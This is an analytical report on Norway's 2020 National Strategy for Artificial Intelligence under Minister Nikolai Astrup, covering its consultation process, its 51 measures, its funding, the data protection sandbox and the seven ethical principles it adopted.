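# Nikolai Astrup and Norway's 2020 National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence

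## How was the strategy prepared, and who was consulted?

Nikolai Astrup, Norway's Minister of Digitalisation, presented the country's National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence on 14 January 2020. In a national AI strategy, a government explains what it means by artificial intelligence (AI), where it wants the country to develop and use it, and what it plans to do about matters such as research, data, skills, law and ethics. Such a strategy is a policy programme and is not legally binding. The Norwegian Ministry of Local Government and Modernisation's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2020) contains 51 measures, has no end date, and covers the civilian public and private sectors but not defence. According to *Neste steg for kunstig intelligens* (2023), a Conservative Party paper, it was the first AI strategy from any Norwegian government and was still the only one three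 and a half years later.

Astrup is a Conservative who served in Prime Minister Erna Solberg's government. He became Minister of Digitalisation on 22 January 2019, according to a chronology by Morten Dalsmo, a director at the research institute SINTEF, in *Nasjonal AI-strategi* (2020). He worked from the Ministry of Local Government and Modernisation (the ministry), whose officials wrote the strategy.

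### Why Norway wanted a strategy

Finland and Sweden already had national AI strategies when Astrup took office. Denmark launched its own on 14 March 2019, ten months before Norway, with a statement from its Ministry of Industry, Business and Financial Affairs, *Denmark should be a frontrunner in responsible development and use of artificial intelligence* (2019).

Tore Tennøe was director of the Norwegian Board of Technology, a public body that advises parliament and government on new technology. "We are far behind other countries," he said soon after Astrup announced the work, adding that Norway could now learn from those ahead. The Board complained that the government's long-term plan for research and higher education treated AI mostly as one example of digitalisation. The European Commission, by contrast, wanted to raise its AI funding by €1.5 billion by 2020, and EU countries, Norway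 and Switzerland were strongly encouraged to produce strategies with investment plans by mid-2019. Tennøe recommended that Norway concentrate on fields where it had good data and large needs, and named health, public services, sustainable energy and clean oceans.

Businesses also pushed for a national AI strategy. In their digitalisation strategy, Digital21, Norwegian companies had named AI, big data, autonomous systems and the Internet of Things (physical objects that send data over networks) as the most important technologies for the country. In November 2018 slides put online by the Royal Norwegian Society of Sciences and Letters (DKNVS, 2018), the speakers asked whether those priorities could become the basis of a national AI strategy. The Confederation of Norwegian Enterprise (NHO) then called for one outright. Dalsmo dates that call to 13 December 2019, but he places it between events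 of December 2018 and January 2019, so he probably meant 2018.

### From announcement to draft

Astrup announced the strategy two weeks after taking office, at the Lerchendal conference in Trondheim, a yearly meeting on technology and innovation. Dalsmo gives the date as 5 February 2019. Astrup's name is not in the conference programme, Tekna's *Jakten på det nye Norge* (2019), but that version is dated 31 January and marked as subject to change.

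A press release followed on 8 February, the Norwegian Ministry of Local Government and Modernisation's *Norwegian government to introduce a national strategy for artificial intelligence* (2019). It set out five themes:

- education, research and innovation
- the adoption of AI, including digital skills, changes in working life and use in the public sector
- commercial opportunities, including regulation and access to data
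- enabling technologies such as broadband, 5G and high-performance computing
- ethical guidelines, data protection and security

Astrup asked for input from companies, public bodies, universities and NGOs, and promised that the needs of industry would be an important part of the work. The ministry kept to the outline it had settled in February, and outside organisations contributed within it. In March the University of Oslo answered four questions from the minister that match the first four themes, and in October an official was still presenting the work under almost the same headings.

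Much of the consultation took place in person. In March Astrup visited Morten Goodwin, an AI researcher at the University of Agder. The University of Oslo timed its memo to coincide with his planned visit to the opening of NORA, a network of Norwegian AI research groups, on 1 April. In May he joined a roundtable on digital ethics held by the telecoms company Telenor and Negotia, a union for private-sector employees. Telenor's *Norway begins important conversations on ethical Artificial Intelligence* presents the event as a starting point for the strategy, although the ministry had begun work on it three months earlier.

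Meanwhile, a working group from several ministries was preparing the text. By April, the group was using the European Commission's definition of AI, according to slides from the Ministry of Transport (Samferdselsdepartementet, 2019). Most of the written submissions arrived later.

The next known step was a discussion in Skate, a forum of public-sector leaders that advises on the digitalisation of public services. Christine Hafskjold presented the work there for the ministry. The title slide of her presentation, *Strategi for kunstig intelligens* (Hafskjold, 2019), is dated 16 September, but the ministry's case paper, *Nasjonal strategi for kunstig intelligens* (Kommunal- og moderniseringsdepartementet, 2019), is dated 30 September and gives the meeting date as 16 October. The October date is almost certainly right, because both documents give Skate's members until the end of week 43 (21 to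 27 October 2019) to send in anything they had not raised at the meeting. That deadline fits a meeting the week before much better than one five weeks earlier.

Hafskjold titled one slide "This year's Christmas present to the Minister of Digitalisation?" (translated). At the time, the working group was discussing a first draft. A new draft was due to circulate within government for formal comment in November, the minister was to receive the strategy by Christmas, and the launch was planned for just after New Year. The work roughly kept to this schedule. In slides for a union conference earlier in the year, Kommunal- og moderniseringsdepartementet (2019) had promised a finished strategy within 2019, a deadline Astrup missed by two weeks.

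Under her timetable, outside organisations gave their input before a draft existed, and only people inside government could comment on the draft itself. In other respects the process was fairly open. Astrup wrote in his foreword to the strategy that the government's website carried an overview of "most of these meetings" and all the written input he had received. Contributors could read one another's submissions while the work was still going on. For example, the lawyers' association, writing in September, discussed several universities' submissions and endorsed an earlier proposal for an ethics council.

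The Skate discussion was more closed. The case paper and slides are public, but the ministry withheld the accompanying discussion note, citing section 15 of the Freedom of Information Act, which covers documents for internal preparation. Hafskjold's slides show that the note dealt with the definition of AI, the goals for responsible use, and possible measures on data and on the Norwegian language. The ministry's specific proposals on these topics are not public. The decision it put to Skate also changed. In the case paper, Skate was only to take note of the matter, but in the slides it was to urge the ministry to take account of Skate's advice.

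### What the contributors asked for

Almost everyone wanted better access to data. Goodwin, in *Innspel til regjeringas arbeid med nasjonal strategi for kunstig intelligens*, proposed to "nationalise public data" (translated) in anonymised form to give researchers easier access. Abelia, the employers' association for technology and knowledge businesses, with about 2,300 member companies, proposed "data trusts" on the British model in its *Innspill til nasjonal strategi for kunstig intelligens*. These would set standard terms under which small firms could apply for public data that cannot be fully open, without long and costly legal work each time. Virke, which represents 22,000 businesses and organisations in trade and services, asked in its *Innspill til nasjonal strategi for kunstig intelligens* (2019) for public data lakes (large shared stores of data) with analysis tools attached, because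 small companies could not otherwise keep up with large ones.

Abelia and Virke also agreed that the problem was public bodies interpreting the same privacy rules differently. Abelia gave the example of data protection officers at different hospitals who made contradictory demands. Virke proposed giving somebody, perhaps a stronger Data Protection Authority, the capacity to settle such questions quickly.

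In the University of Oslo's *Første innspill til strategien for kunstig intelligens* (2019), the faculty of mathematics and natural sciences asked for Norwegian training data, including data annotated by hand to show the algorithm what to learn. Language technology has to suit Norwegian, and for such a small language community that work falls to universities and the state, not to companies abroad. The faculty also reported an acute shortage of GPUs, the processors that do most of the computing in machine learning. Finland was planning a system with 320 of them, far more than Norway, and the faculty wanted national capacity so that researchers would not have to depend on Google and Amazon. Goodwin went further and asked whether Norway could host an equivalent of CERN for AI.

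The contributors disagreed about whether a lack of study places was the main problem in education. The university wanted money for more places, and so did Abelia, which pointed out that only one in three first-choice applicants to ICT degrees got in. Virke, however, concluded that the degrees did not match what employers needed, citing a survey in which unemployment among ICT graduates was nearly twice the average for all master's graduates. Virke and the Board of Technology both wanted Norway to copy Finland's free online course, *Elements of AI*.

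*Nasjonal strategi for kunstig intelligens* (2019), from Juristforbundet, the Norwegian lawyers' association, examines legal obstacles, using the self-driving buses in Stavanger and Oslo as its example. The Road Traffic Act does not forbid driverless vehicles, but several of its provisions assume a driver, so the trials needed a special act of parliament. The association suspected that many other laws contain the same unstated assumption, and asked for a committee to separate the cases where a human has to decide from those where the drafters had not imagined an alternative. It also wanted regulatory sandboxes, in which organisations can test new technology within set limits without immediately facing every normal legal consequence.

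The most cautious submission came from NENT, the national research ethics committee for science and technology. NENT's *Innspill til nasjonal strategi for kunstig intelligens* (2019) makes nine points, starting from the view that the effects of AI are difficult or impossible to foresee. The committee saw a need for systematic studies of the risks and wanted citizens to help decide what the research is for. It thought the authorities should require that someone can establish who is responsible when an AI system's decision turns out to be wrong. It preferred "glass boxes", systems that people can inspect, but admitted that a black box will often perform better. It also warned against both moral panic about superintelligence and inflated promises made to attract funding.

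The Norwegian National Human Rights Institution (NIM) made a similar point on legal grounds. Its *Innspill til regjeringens arbeid med strategi for kunstig intelligens* (2019) quoted the European Court of Human Rights, which holds that a state with a pioneering role in new technology "bears special responsibility for striking the right balance". If Norway wanted to use AI early, it would have to develop legal safeguards at the same pace. NIM proposed no particular measure. Abelia, by contrast, worried that attention to ethical problems could end in paralysis, and wanted measures that would make the use of AI possible rather than stop it.

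The unions contributed mainly through a joint declaration, which Negotia and Telenor presented to Astrup on 2 July 2019 and Telenor (2019) offered as a possible foundation for the strategy. The signatories of Telenor's *Erklæring om ansvarlig bruk av kunstig intelligens i arbeidslivet* (2019) include the union confederation YS and the unions Tekna, NITO, Parat and Finansforbundet, as well as NHO, Abelia, Virke and large companies such as Equinor and DNB. They backed the EU's ethics guidelines and asked for protection of employees' privacy throughout a system's development and for joint training by government, employers and unions. LO, Norway's largest union confederation, did not sign. The lawyers' association came closest to being a union writing on its own behalf. Juristforbundet's *Juss og rettssikkerhet. Fra regulering til etterlevelse* describes the association as both an interest organisation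 and an employees' organisation.

These documents were not fully independent of one another, so agreement between them is weak evidence that several organisations reached the same conclusion separately. Abelia thanked Telenor, Microsoft, DNV GL and SINTEF, among others, for their help with its submission. Virke's submission came out of a forum with members from Google, Accenture and other consultancies. Abelia and Virke both signed the Telenor declaration, and its sentence about the growing share of decisions that AI will support also appears word for word in Abelia's submission.

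### Requests and the final text

A match between a submission and the strategy does not prove that one caused the other, as the regulatory sandbox shows. The lawyers' association had asked the government to consider sandboxes in a few well-chosen areas, and had mentioned privacy by design as something to test in them. The government went further in the strategy and promised to set up a sandbox for data protection under the Data Protection Authority. But the association wrote on 13 September, only a month before the Skate meeting, and the ministry also had other models to draw on. It described in some detail the British data protection regulator's sandbox and one that Norway's financial supervisor opened in December 2019. The ministry also counted the special act for self-driving vehicles among Norway's existing sandboxes, whereas the association had cited the same act as a sign of badly adapted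 law.

The strategy gave the University of Oslo's request for language data its own chapter section, with five measures. The government would recommend that public bodies deposit their texts in Språkbanken, the National Library's collection of language data, and would write standard contract clauses to give the public sector rights to the language resources that translation services produce. These measures address the university's main point in a weaker form, since depositing texts is only a recommendation and none of the five measures pays for the annotation that the university had described as costly manual work. Norwegian-language measures were also on Skate's agenda in October, so the public agencies may have had as much influence here as the university.

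Abelia fared worse with two of its more concrete proposals. It wanted Norway to secure full participation in the Digital Europe Programme, from which the EU planned to spend €9.2 billion on AI and related fields. The government said it would "consider Norway's participation" from 2021. Abelia also proposed data trusts. The ministry briefly explained the concept but did not include a data trust among its six measures on data, which consist of a white paper, a resource centre, guidance and further consideration of policy instruments. The strategy left out military AI, as Abelia wanted, but a civilian ministry would very likely have done so anyway.

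An ethics body had the widest support of any single proposal. Abelia suggested an advisory body modelled on Canada's AI council or Norway's Biotechnology Advisory Board, with members from business and research. Virke wanted a committee like the one through which the Norwegian press judges complaints against itself, and wanted it to review the EU's guidelines on Norway's behalf. The lawyers' association asked for an interdisciplinary national council. The government promised an advisory body in the strategy's summary, but mentioned it alongside the sandbox and seems to have limited both to data protection. That is much narrower than the three organisations' proposals, since much of what they had in mind, such as the use of AI in policing or the choices built into autonomous vehicles, raises ethical questions that data protection law does not settle.

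## What did the strategy commit the government to do?

The government's central aim was for Norway to lead in developing and using AI that respects individual rights and freedoms. The Ministry of Local Government and Modernisation also saw a commercial case for this. It accepted that Norway and Europe could not match the resources of the United States and China, but thought they could compete in trustworthy AI and in some industrial applications.

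The strategy covers only the civilian sector. The ministry set no end date for it because the technology keeps changing. The ministry expected to adjust and evaluate the strategy "at appropriate intervals", but it did not name an evaluator or set a date for an evaluation.

The strategy has five chapters. Chapter 1 explains what AI is. Chapter 2 covers the data, language, law and infrastructure that form the basis for AI. Chapter 3 deals with research, education and skills, chapter 4 with innovation in business and the public sector, and chapter 5 with trustworthy AI, including security. The 51 measures are the items listed under the heading "The Government will" in chapters 2 to 5.

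In the strategy's summary, the government promised to invest in AI where Norway has "distinct advantages", and named health, seas and oceans, public administration, energy and mobility. For research, it also pointed to the priorities of its long-term research plan, which include the environment and civil protection but not mobility. In the chapter on innovation, it added oil and gas. Of the five fields in the summary, only health and public administration have measures of their own.

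### Data, language and law

The government wanted companies, researchers and civil society to make more use of public data. Norwegian law did not oblige agencies to open their data, although the government had already told them in a circular to make data from new or upgraded IT systems available in machine-readable form. The strategy's measures include a resource centre for data sharing and a common catalogue of the interfaces that computer systems use to fetch data from each other.

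Companies own their data, and the government preferred to let them decide whether to share it. One of the ministry's examples was Diskos, a database that the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate and the oil companies set up in 1995. The companies store their exploration data together and compete in interpreting it. The ministry admitted that voluntary sharing is often hard to achieve, and said the authorities could impose sharing if necessary, for example in the public interest, provided that companies and individuals kept control of their data. It did not explain how companies could keep control of data they were required to share.

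Public contracts and licences were the most likely way to obtain data from businesses, since agencies had seldom used them to request it. The government promised guidance and standard clauses for contracts, but for licences it would only examine whether a requirement to provide data was suitable. It left who owns data and who profits from it to a white paper, a policy report to parliament.

Besides the deposits in Språkbanken and the new contract clauses, the government promised two white papers. One would cover language in general, and the other Sami language, culture and society, with a focus on digitalisation. The ministry called the Sami languages particularly vulnerable, but the second white paper is the only measure devoted to them, so the government in effect postponed its decisions on Sami language data.

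The government also promised to review laws that hamper "appropriate and desired" uses of AI. Some of these laws define the same term differently. The tax and welfare administrations, for instance, have different definitions of income, so a system that combines their data can produce misleading results. Agencies that collect personal data under a statute also have little freedom to use it for anything else, and the government wanted to give them more. In health care, the law gave hospitals no clear basis for using one patient's data to treat another without consent. Researchers could get an exemption from confidentiality, but it no longer applied once doctors used the resulting tool for treatment, even if the tool still needed the research data.

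The ministry was wary of new rules. It argued that early regulation could hold back innovation, and that the same technology often has good and bad uses. For example, the methods behind deepfakes can also produce synthetic data, which can replace real personal data in training and testing.

The strategy promised one new requirement, that new public administration systems using AI be transparent and accountable. At the time, all of the state's automated case-handling systems followed rules that people had programmed, so agencies could give reasons for each decision, as the Public Administration Act requires. A machine learning system derives its rules from data, which can make the reasons harder to give. The promised requirement covers only new systems and does not specify what an agency has to disclose or to whom. AI Watch's *Norway*, a European Commission summary, describes it more broadly,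 as a requirement that all AI in government be transparent and explainable.

### Computing power, research and skills

The government wrote in the strategy's summary that national and international resources would provide enough computing power. The national resources were too small for some fields, such as astrophysics and marine research, and the ministry noted that international centres could have up to 100 times their capacity. Norway took part in EuroHPC, a European supercomputing partnership, but from 2021 staying in it would depend on joining two EU programmes, Horizon Europe and Digital Europe. Norway had signed a non-binding declaration of intent for Horizon Europe but had not decided whether to join Digital Europe. The measure on supercomputing therefore committed the government only to "consider further participation", which is much weaker than the promise in the summary.

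In research, the government relied on the centre schemes that the Research Council of Norway already ran, rather than announcing a new centre for AI. Two existing centres, BigInsight and Sirius, worked on big data and data analysis. The government wanted to concentrate AI funding on strong groups in which universities and industry work together, because a small country cannot be expert in the whole field.

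Universities design their own degrees, so the government could mostly just state expectations and pay for places. Institutions planned over 350 more places in AI, robotics and data science from 2020 than they had in 2017. Official statistics did not count AI degrees separately, so the ministry had to ask the institutions to count their own graduates. They reported more than 400 master's graduates a year with an AI profile, though they may have used different definitions. One of the strategy's measures was to build a better knowledge base on AI degrees and graduates.

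For the general public, the government chose *Elements of AI*, the free Finnish course that Virke and the Board of Technology had wanted Norway to copy. More than 230,000 people had registered in its first eighteen months, and 15 to 20 per cent had completed every module. The government promised a Norwegian version through NTNU, the technical university in Trondheim, and a campaign in which employers commit to helping their staff through the course. This is one of the most concrete measures in the strategy, since it specifies both the course and its provider.

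Chapter 4 treats the public sector as both a user and a buyer of AI. The State Educational Loan Fund had already used machine learning to choose which students' residence information to check. In 2018 it selected 15,000 students that way and 10,000 at random, and machine learning was twice as effective at finding students who had not documented where they lived. The government wanted more such trials. It promised guidance on responsible use, because agencies that were unsure of the law might be "unduly reticent".

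Public bodies also bought goods and services worth more than NOK 500 billion a year, usually without talking to suppliers about what they needed. The government promised a programme to bring agencies and start-ups together, and guidelines on who should own an AI system that a company develops with an agency. The ministry's example was Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, which had worked with Google DeepMind on a system for detecting eye disease. DeepMind owned the final system, and the hospital could use it free for a set number of years.

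### The data protection sandbox

A company that wants to train an AI system on personal data should collect no more than it needs, and it may normally use the data only for the purpose it stated when collecting it. Training, however, tends to require a lot of data, often gathered for some other purpose. Because the rules are general and the technology is new, the company may misread them and find out only when the system is in use, or be too cautious and abandon a lawful project. Abelia and Virke had complained in 2019 that even public bodies interpreted the rules differently. In a sandbox, the company can work through such questions with the regulator while developing the system.

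The British sandbox that the ministry used as a model was still a trial, run by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). The ICO chose ten organisations from open applications and gave them free guidance from its staff. It also offered them some reassurance about enforcement during development and testing. One participant, Heathrow Airport, wanted to know whether it could use facial recognition for check-in, bag drop and security. Another, TrustElevate, was developing a way to check the ages of children who use social media. The law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth later wrote in *Regulatory Sandboxes are Gaining Traction with European Data Protection Authorities* (2021) that the Norwegian sandbox followed the ICO's framework.

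The government expected firms in the sandbox to understand the rules better and get their systems to market sooner. Their systems could then serve as examples for other firms. The Data Protection Authority would learn about the technology, spot risks early and use this knowledge to write guidance for everyone else. In slides on the website of Digdir, the Norwegian Digitalisation Agency, the authority added that firms could discover weaknesses in their systems early.

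The ministry used the term "regulatory sandbox" both for changes in the law that permit trials, such as the act on self-driving vehicles, and for close supervision by a regulator. On data protection, it promised supervision and guidance but no exemptions. This helps only where the law is unclear, so a hospital that could not lawfully use research data in treatment would still be unable to do so after taking part in the sandbox. The ministry also did not say whether participants would get the reassurance about enforcement that the ICO offered.

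The ministry also thought it "makes little sense" to talk about a single sandbox for all AI, because AI systems serve different purposes and fall under different laws and authorities. Norway's maritime authorities, for example, approve test areas for autonomous ships, while the Medicines Agency supervises the software in surgical robots. The ministry wanted each sandbox to be run by those best qualified to test the system, which for smart cities might be local government. This is sensible, but it leaves a gap for systems that fall under several laws at once. A diagnostic tool trained on patient records raises questions for both the Medicines Agency and the Data Protection Authority, and a sandbox at one cannot settle questions for the other. The government promised only to be "receptive to requests" for further sandboxes.

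### How firm were the 51 measures?

The first verb of each measure gives a rough idea of how firmly the government committed itself.

| First verb | Chapter 2 | Chapter 3 | Chapter 4 | Chapter 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Establish | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Present | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Consider | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Encourage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Other verbs | 10 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 28 |
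| Total | 24 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 51 |

"Establish" is the strongest of the four verbs because anyone can later check whether the thing exists. The eight measures include the data protection sandbox, a platform for analysing health data and a marketplace for cloud services. The government had already announced at least three of them. The resource centre for data sharing and the start-up programme were in its digitalisation strategy for the public sector, and Digital Clearinghouse Norway, a forum for consumer, competition and data protection authorities, was in a white paper on consumers.

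The six "present" measures promise five white papers and a bill on broadband. They are just as easy to check, but a white paper may contain hardly any firm proposals. The government could carry out all six "consider" measures without changing anything. These measures cover several of the decisions that would cost money or put obligations on companies, such as joining EU programmes and requiring access to business data.

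All three "encourage" measures are in chapter 5. The government would encourage people to base AI on ethical principles and human rights, industry to set up its own standards or certification schemes, and universities to consider giving privacy and ethics a central place in AI programmes. It would also "expect" supervisory authorities to have the competence and authority to oversee AI, although this measure gives them neither. The chapter closest to the strategy's central aim has the softest wording, partly because the sandbox and the transparency requirement are in chapter 2. Data protection law was also already binding, and the ministry expected the European Commission to propose AI legislation in 2020.

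The other 28 measures vary widely in how firmly they commit the government. The promise to "set requirements" for transparency is arguably stronger than most of the "establish" measures, because it would bind public agencies. The promises to stimulate public debate and facilitate the rollout of 5G are weaker, because they have no clear point of completion. No measure has its own deadline or a named ministry responsible for it.

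### Funding

The strategy also assigns no sum of money to any measure. NordForsk's *National AI Strategies in the Nordic Countries* points out that it mentions funding for specific projects but gives no total for its implementation. Most of the amounts it lists are existing spending.

The main figure for AI research is almost NOK 400 million, which a 2019 calculation put at over 40 per cent of the Research Council's ICT funding. The figure includes robotics and big data, so the amount for AI alone was smaller. The ministry reported about NOK 1.4 billion for ICT in 2018, and 40 per cent of that would be NOK 560 million, so the 2019 calculation probably used a narrower definition of ICT funding. The trend is clearer than the exact amount, as a graph in the Norwegian Government's *Developing and leveraging AI*, the web version of chapter 3, shows annual funding for a similar category rising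 from about NOK 150 million in 2015 to about NOK 400 million in 2019, while other areas of ICT stayed at around NOK 100 million each.

Denmark attached new money to its strategy. *Faktaark — National strategi for kunstig intelligens*, a fact sheet from the Danish business ministry (Erhvervsministeriet), lists DKK 60 million for new initiatives, including a DKK 20 million investment pool, spread over four years, for companies whose business model builds on AI. The Danish government had also set aside DKK 295 million for research in new digital technologies and hoped to create a DKK 200 million fund with municipalities and regions, but neither sum was for AI alone. The DKK 60 million in new money is far less than the research funding Norway reported, but Norway's figure covered a year of existing research grants, and its strategy added no stated amount to them. NordForsk reports that Denmark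 later cut its strategy's budget from €9.2 million to €5 million.

The government promised to "take an initiative" to encourage research cooperation with the private sector along the lines of WASP, a Swedish research programme in AI and autonomous systems that the ministry held up as an inspiration. WASP had SEK 3 billion to spend by the end of 2026 and planned to train at least 400 new PhDs. Its money came from a private foundation, the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation, rather than the Swedish state. Norway's closest counterpart in the strategy was much smaller, an AI laboratory at NTNU that Telenor had started with about NOK 50 million. The Norwegian government already topped up private donations of at least NOK 3 million to long-term basic research by 25 per cent, but it could not create a donor as large as the Wallenberg foundation.

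Norway had no scheme specifically for AI research and development in business, but companies could use SkatteFUNN, which gives tax deductions for any research and development. A mapping of Norwegian innovation funding on the Research Council of Norway's website calls SkatteFUNN by far the most important single measure in monetary terms. In the March 2020 slides *Regjeringens KI-strategi*, Hafskjold (2020) used the phrase "continued investment" (translated) for both ICT research and business support.

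There is a reasonable case for this approach. The ministry assumed that companies invest less in research than is best for society, a problem not limited to AI. A general tax deduction addresses it without requiring officials to decide which projects count as AI. The difficulty of drawing that line had already made it hard to count AI graduates. AI projects had also done well in open competition, and their funding had more than doubled in a few years without a dedicated programme. Projects that combined good AI research with advanced applications had a strong chance of winning, which should have steered money towards fields where Norway already had expertise.

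But general schemes mostly follow existing demand. A tax deduction helps a company that has already decided to do research and has the staff for it, but does less for one that has never tried AI. Sweden's innovation agency, Vinnova, therefore offered grants of up to SEK 500,000 for a first AI project. Norway's nearest equivalent, a scheme linked to SkatteFUNN, provided up to 50 hours of a researcher's time, enough to discuss an idea but hardly enough to build a system. General schemes also work badly for shared resources such as supercomputers and annotated Norwegian text, which no single applicant has much reason to pay for. The Norwegian Board of Technology's *Wanted knowledge promotion for AI* criticised the government for treating AI mainly as an example of digitalisation. That criticism is strongest for these shared resources, because the University of Oslo had said researchers lacked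 computing power and language data.

The state later turned to earmarked funding. It pledged at least NOK 1 billion for AI research over five years, according to NTNU's *AI what will it take for Norway to succeed*. The Research Council of Norway also funds national AI centres with up to NOK 200 million each.

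## How did Astrup weigh AI's promise against its risks?

Astrup was optimistic about AI and treated its risks as problems that good principles could manage. In the February 2019 press release from the Norwegian Ministry of Local Government and Modernisation, he said AI could help solve problems in society, improve public services and create wealth. His example was a project at Oslo University Hospital that aimed to diagnose cancer more precisely than pathologists could. He also said that ethics and the protection of personal data posed difficulties, and that "technology must serve people". In a social media post that May, Astrup (2019) called AI a means to an end, "and a powerful one if we use it right".

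Around the launch, Telenor quoted Astrup as believing that AI could affect society as much as the internet had. He thought Norway had the infrastructure for AI but too few workers who understood its basics. On 10 January 2020, at Telenor's offices outside Oslo, he therefore challenged employers to put their staff through the course *Elements of AI*, and said he wanted more than 100,000 Norwegians to complete it. This target was very ambitious, since on the ministry's figures only about 35,000 to 46,000 people worldwide had finished the course in its first eighteen months.

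### Trust as a competitive advantage

In his foreword to the strategy, Astrup says he thinks an ageing population, climate change and globalisation will force Norway to work more efficiently to keep its level of welfare. He concedes that the United States and China have come far with consumer applications, but he sees Norway's strength in its industry and public sector, which are more digitalised than those of most other countries. He calls the country world-leading in the process industry, green shipping, aquaculture and petroleum. He adds that trust and respect for privacy characterise Norwegian society, and that leading the way in trustworthy AI "may prove a key advantage in today's global competition".

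Most of this is plausible. A country with advanced shipping and fish farming has the data and the customers for AI in those industries. The last step, that trustworthy AI could be a competitive advantage, is much more speculative. Astrup wrote that it "may prove" to be one, but the ministry listed it among the areas in which Norway and Europe already "have competitive advantages". The ministry cited no study or sales figures for this.

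Trust would help Norwegian companies win customers only if buyers valued trustworthy AI enough to pay more for it or accept a less capable product. Buyers would also need a way to recognise it, since they can rarely inspect how a supplier trained a model. The government planned to encourage industry to create its own labels or certificates, but did not promise to create one itself. And foreign buyers would have to trust Norwegian products, which is different from Norwegians trusting their own institutions.

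The argument also depends on Norwegian firms staying ahead of their competitors, which is its weakest point. Norway took its principles from the EU expert group, so any European company could follow the same ones, and Denmark had announced a similar ambition ten months earlier. The ministry also expected the EU to base legislation on these principles. Every supplier in the European market would then have to comply, leaving Norwegian firms with a head start at best.

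The closest thing to evidence in the strategy is a survey by Consumers International, a federation of consumer groups. Consumers liked what AI could do for them but were unsure how companies used their data and wanted more clarity and control. This suggests some demand for trustworthy products, though what people want in a survey is a poor guide to what they will pay for. The survey also covers only consumer products, a market where Astrup had just conceded that the United States and China were far along. The ministry had no comparable evidence about the oil companies, hospitals and shipowners that would buy industrial AI.

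The argument that trust helps AI adoption is stronger within Norway. People who trust the authorities are more willing to let them hold and reuse data, and Norway has good registry data going back decades. *Neste steg for kunstig intelligens*, a Conservative Party paper, makes this version of the argument and calls such trust decisive for adopting digital technology effectively. But it also reports that only 0.4 per cent of public bodies used AI to a great extent in 2023, as did 5 per cent of businesses in a survey by NHO. Trust and good infrastructure had not been enough to bring AI into wide use.

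### The risks Astrup named

In his foreword, Astrup asks who is responsible for the consequences of an AI's decision, what happens when autonomous systems make decisions people disagree with and, in the worst case, cause harm, and how to keep AI from reinforcing discrimination. He does not answer these questions, but suggests turning to "transparency, explainability and cautious testing" for guidance.

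This advice works best for discrimination. If an agency is open about its data, outsiders can look for bias, and a person who gets an explanation can challenge the decision. A small trial can also reveal skewed results before they affect many people. Cautious testing also makes accidents with autonomous vehicles less likely. But none of the three settles who is responsible. An explanation may show that a faulty sensor caused an accident, but the law still has to determine whether the manufacturer, the owner or the user pays. The ministry gave a partial answer for health care, writing that staff would remain responsible for proper treatment even as automation spread, but none of the 51 measures deals with liability.

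AI decisions have also become harder to explain. Some systems based on deep learning, a form of machine learning, are "black boxes", meaning that nobody can say why a given input produced a given result. In 2020 the ministry thought most AI systems were not like this, and suggested that developers might choose another method where explanations matter. By 2023 the Conservatives were warning in *Neste steg for kunstig intelligens* that decisions can become harder to explain as models grow more powerful. They still wanted people to keep the right to an explanation, with alternative arrangements where a system cannot provide one.

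### The seven principles

The ministry's own text on ethics is much more detailed than Astrup's foreword. The government adopted seven principles from the EU expert group, which regards AI as trustworthy if it is lawful, ethical and robust:

1. Human autonomy and control. People have the right not to be subject to automated processing when the decision significantly affects them, and humans should take part in decisions to check their quality.
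2. Safety and technical robustness. Systems should behave as intended, with as little risk of unexpected harm as possible.
3. Privacy and data protection. AI that uses personal data has to comply with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation.
4. Transparency. People should be able to find out how a system reached a decision about them, and a computer should not pretend to be human.
5. Inclusion, diversity and equal treatment. Developers should remove discriminatory bias when they collect the data, if possible, and correct the system's decisions later if necessary.
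6. Benefit to society and the environment. AI should not harm institutions or democracy.
7. Accountability. Somebody has to answer for a system and its results, both before and after it comes into use, and auditors have to be able to examine it.

The ministry admitted that a system may not be able to satisfy all seven at once. Developers must then justify and document the trade-offs they make. If no trade-off is ethically acceptable, the development and use of the system "should not proceed in its current form".

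This is the strictest rule in the strategy, since it can mean that nobody should use a particular system. But the phrase "in its current form" lets the developer change the system and try again, and the ministry did not say who decides whether a trade-off is acceptable. The rule is also not one of the 51 measures. The corresponding measure only commits the government to encourage AI based on ethical principles.

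### An example: choosing whom to check

The ministry wrote that using AI for official checks raises several dilemmas. An algorithm estimates who has probably broken a rule, and officials then investigate those people, some of whom will have done nothing wrong. The ministry wanted agencies to assess this risk, and the hardship it would cause, before adopting such a system. It also reminded them that people under investigation have legal protections, including the right against self-incrimination.

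In the State Educational Loan Fund's trial, machine learning was twice as effective as random selection at finding students who had not documented where they lived. The ministry did not give the actual rates, but suppose 5 per cent of the randomly selected students lacked documentation. Then 10 per cent of the 15,000 students selected by machine learning, or 1,500, would have lacked it, and the other 13,500 would have had their papers in order. To find 1,500 such students at random, the fund would have to check 30,000 students, 28,500 of whom had their papers in order.

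Machine learning gets the same result as random selection with half as many checks, so it spares many honest students a check. But honest students who resemble earlier rule-breakers are more likely to be checked than other honest students, perhaps year after year, while random selection gives everyone the same chance. Here the benefit to society conflicts with equal treatment.

Privacy can also conflict with equal treatment. To find out whether the system selects students from immigrant families too often, the fund would need data on family background, which it may otherwise have no reason to collect. Publishing the full selection criteria would make the system more transparent, but students who want to cheat could use them to avoid a check. As for human control, a decision to stop someone's benefits plainly "significantly affects" that person, but it is unclear whether a request for documents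 does.

The fund could reduce these conflicts by selecting some students at random, testing the system for bias and having an official make every decision that follows a check. If one group still received an unfair share of the checks, the ministry's rule would require the fund to stop and redesign the system. But the fund itself would judge whether the share was unfair, with no standard for how much unfairness is too much.

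No authority was responsible for enforcing all seven principles, because the ministry left each supervisory authority to oversee AI in its own field. In this example, the Data Protection Authority could act if the fund used students' data unlawfully, and discrimination law applied whether a person or a computer made the selection. Where a principle went further than the law, following it was effectively voluntary.

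### Human-level AI and early regulation

In January 2020 the ministry judged that AI resembling human intelligence, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), was still "a long way" off. It added that progress in many narrow fields does not necessarily bring AGI closer. Astrup's foreword does not mention AGI.

The judgement came almost three years before ChatGPT. As of late 2026, general-purpose models prove new mathematical theorems and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Whether this amounts to AGI depends on the definition, but the leading models no longer fit the ministry's description of narrow AI as mostly systems that perform a single task, such as image processing.

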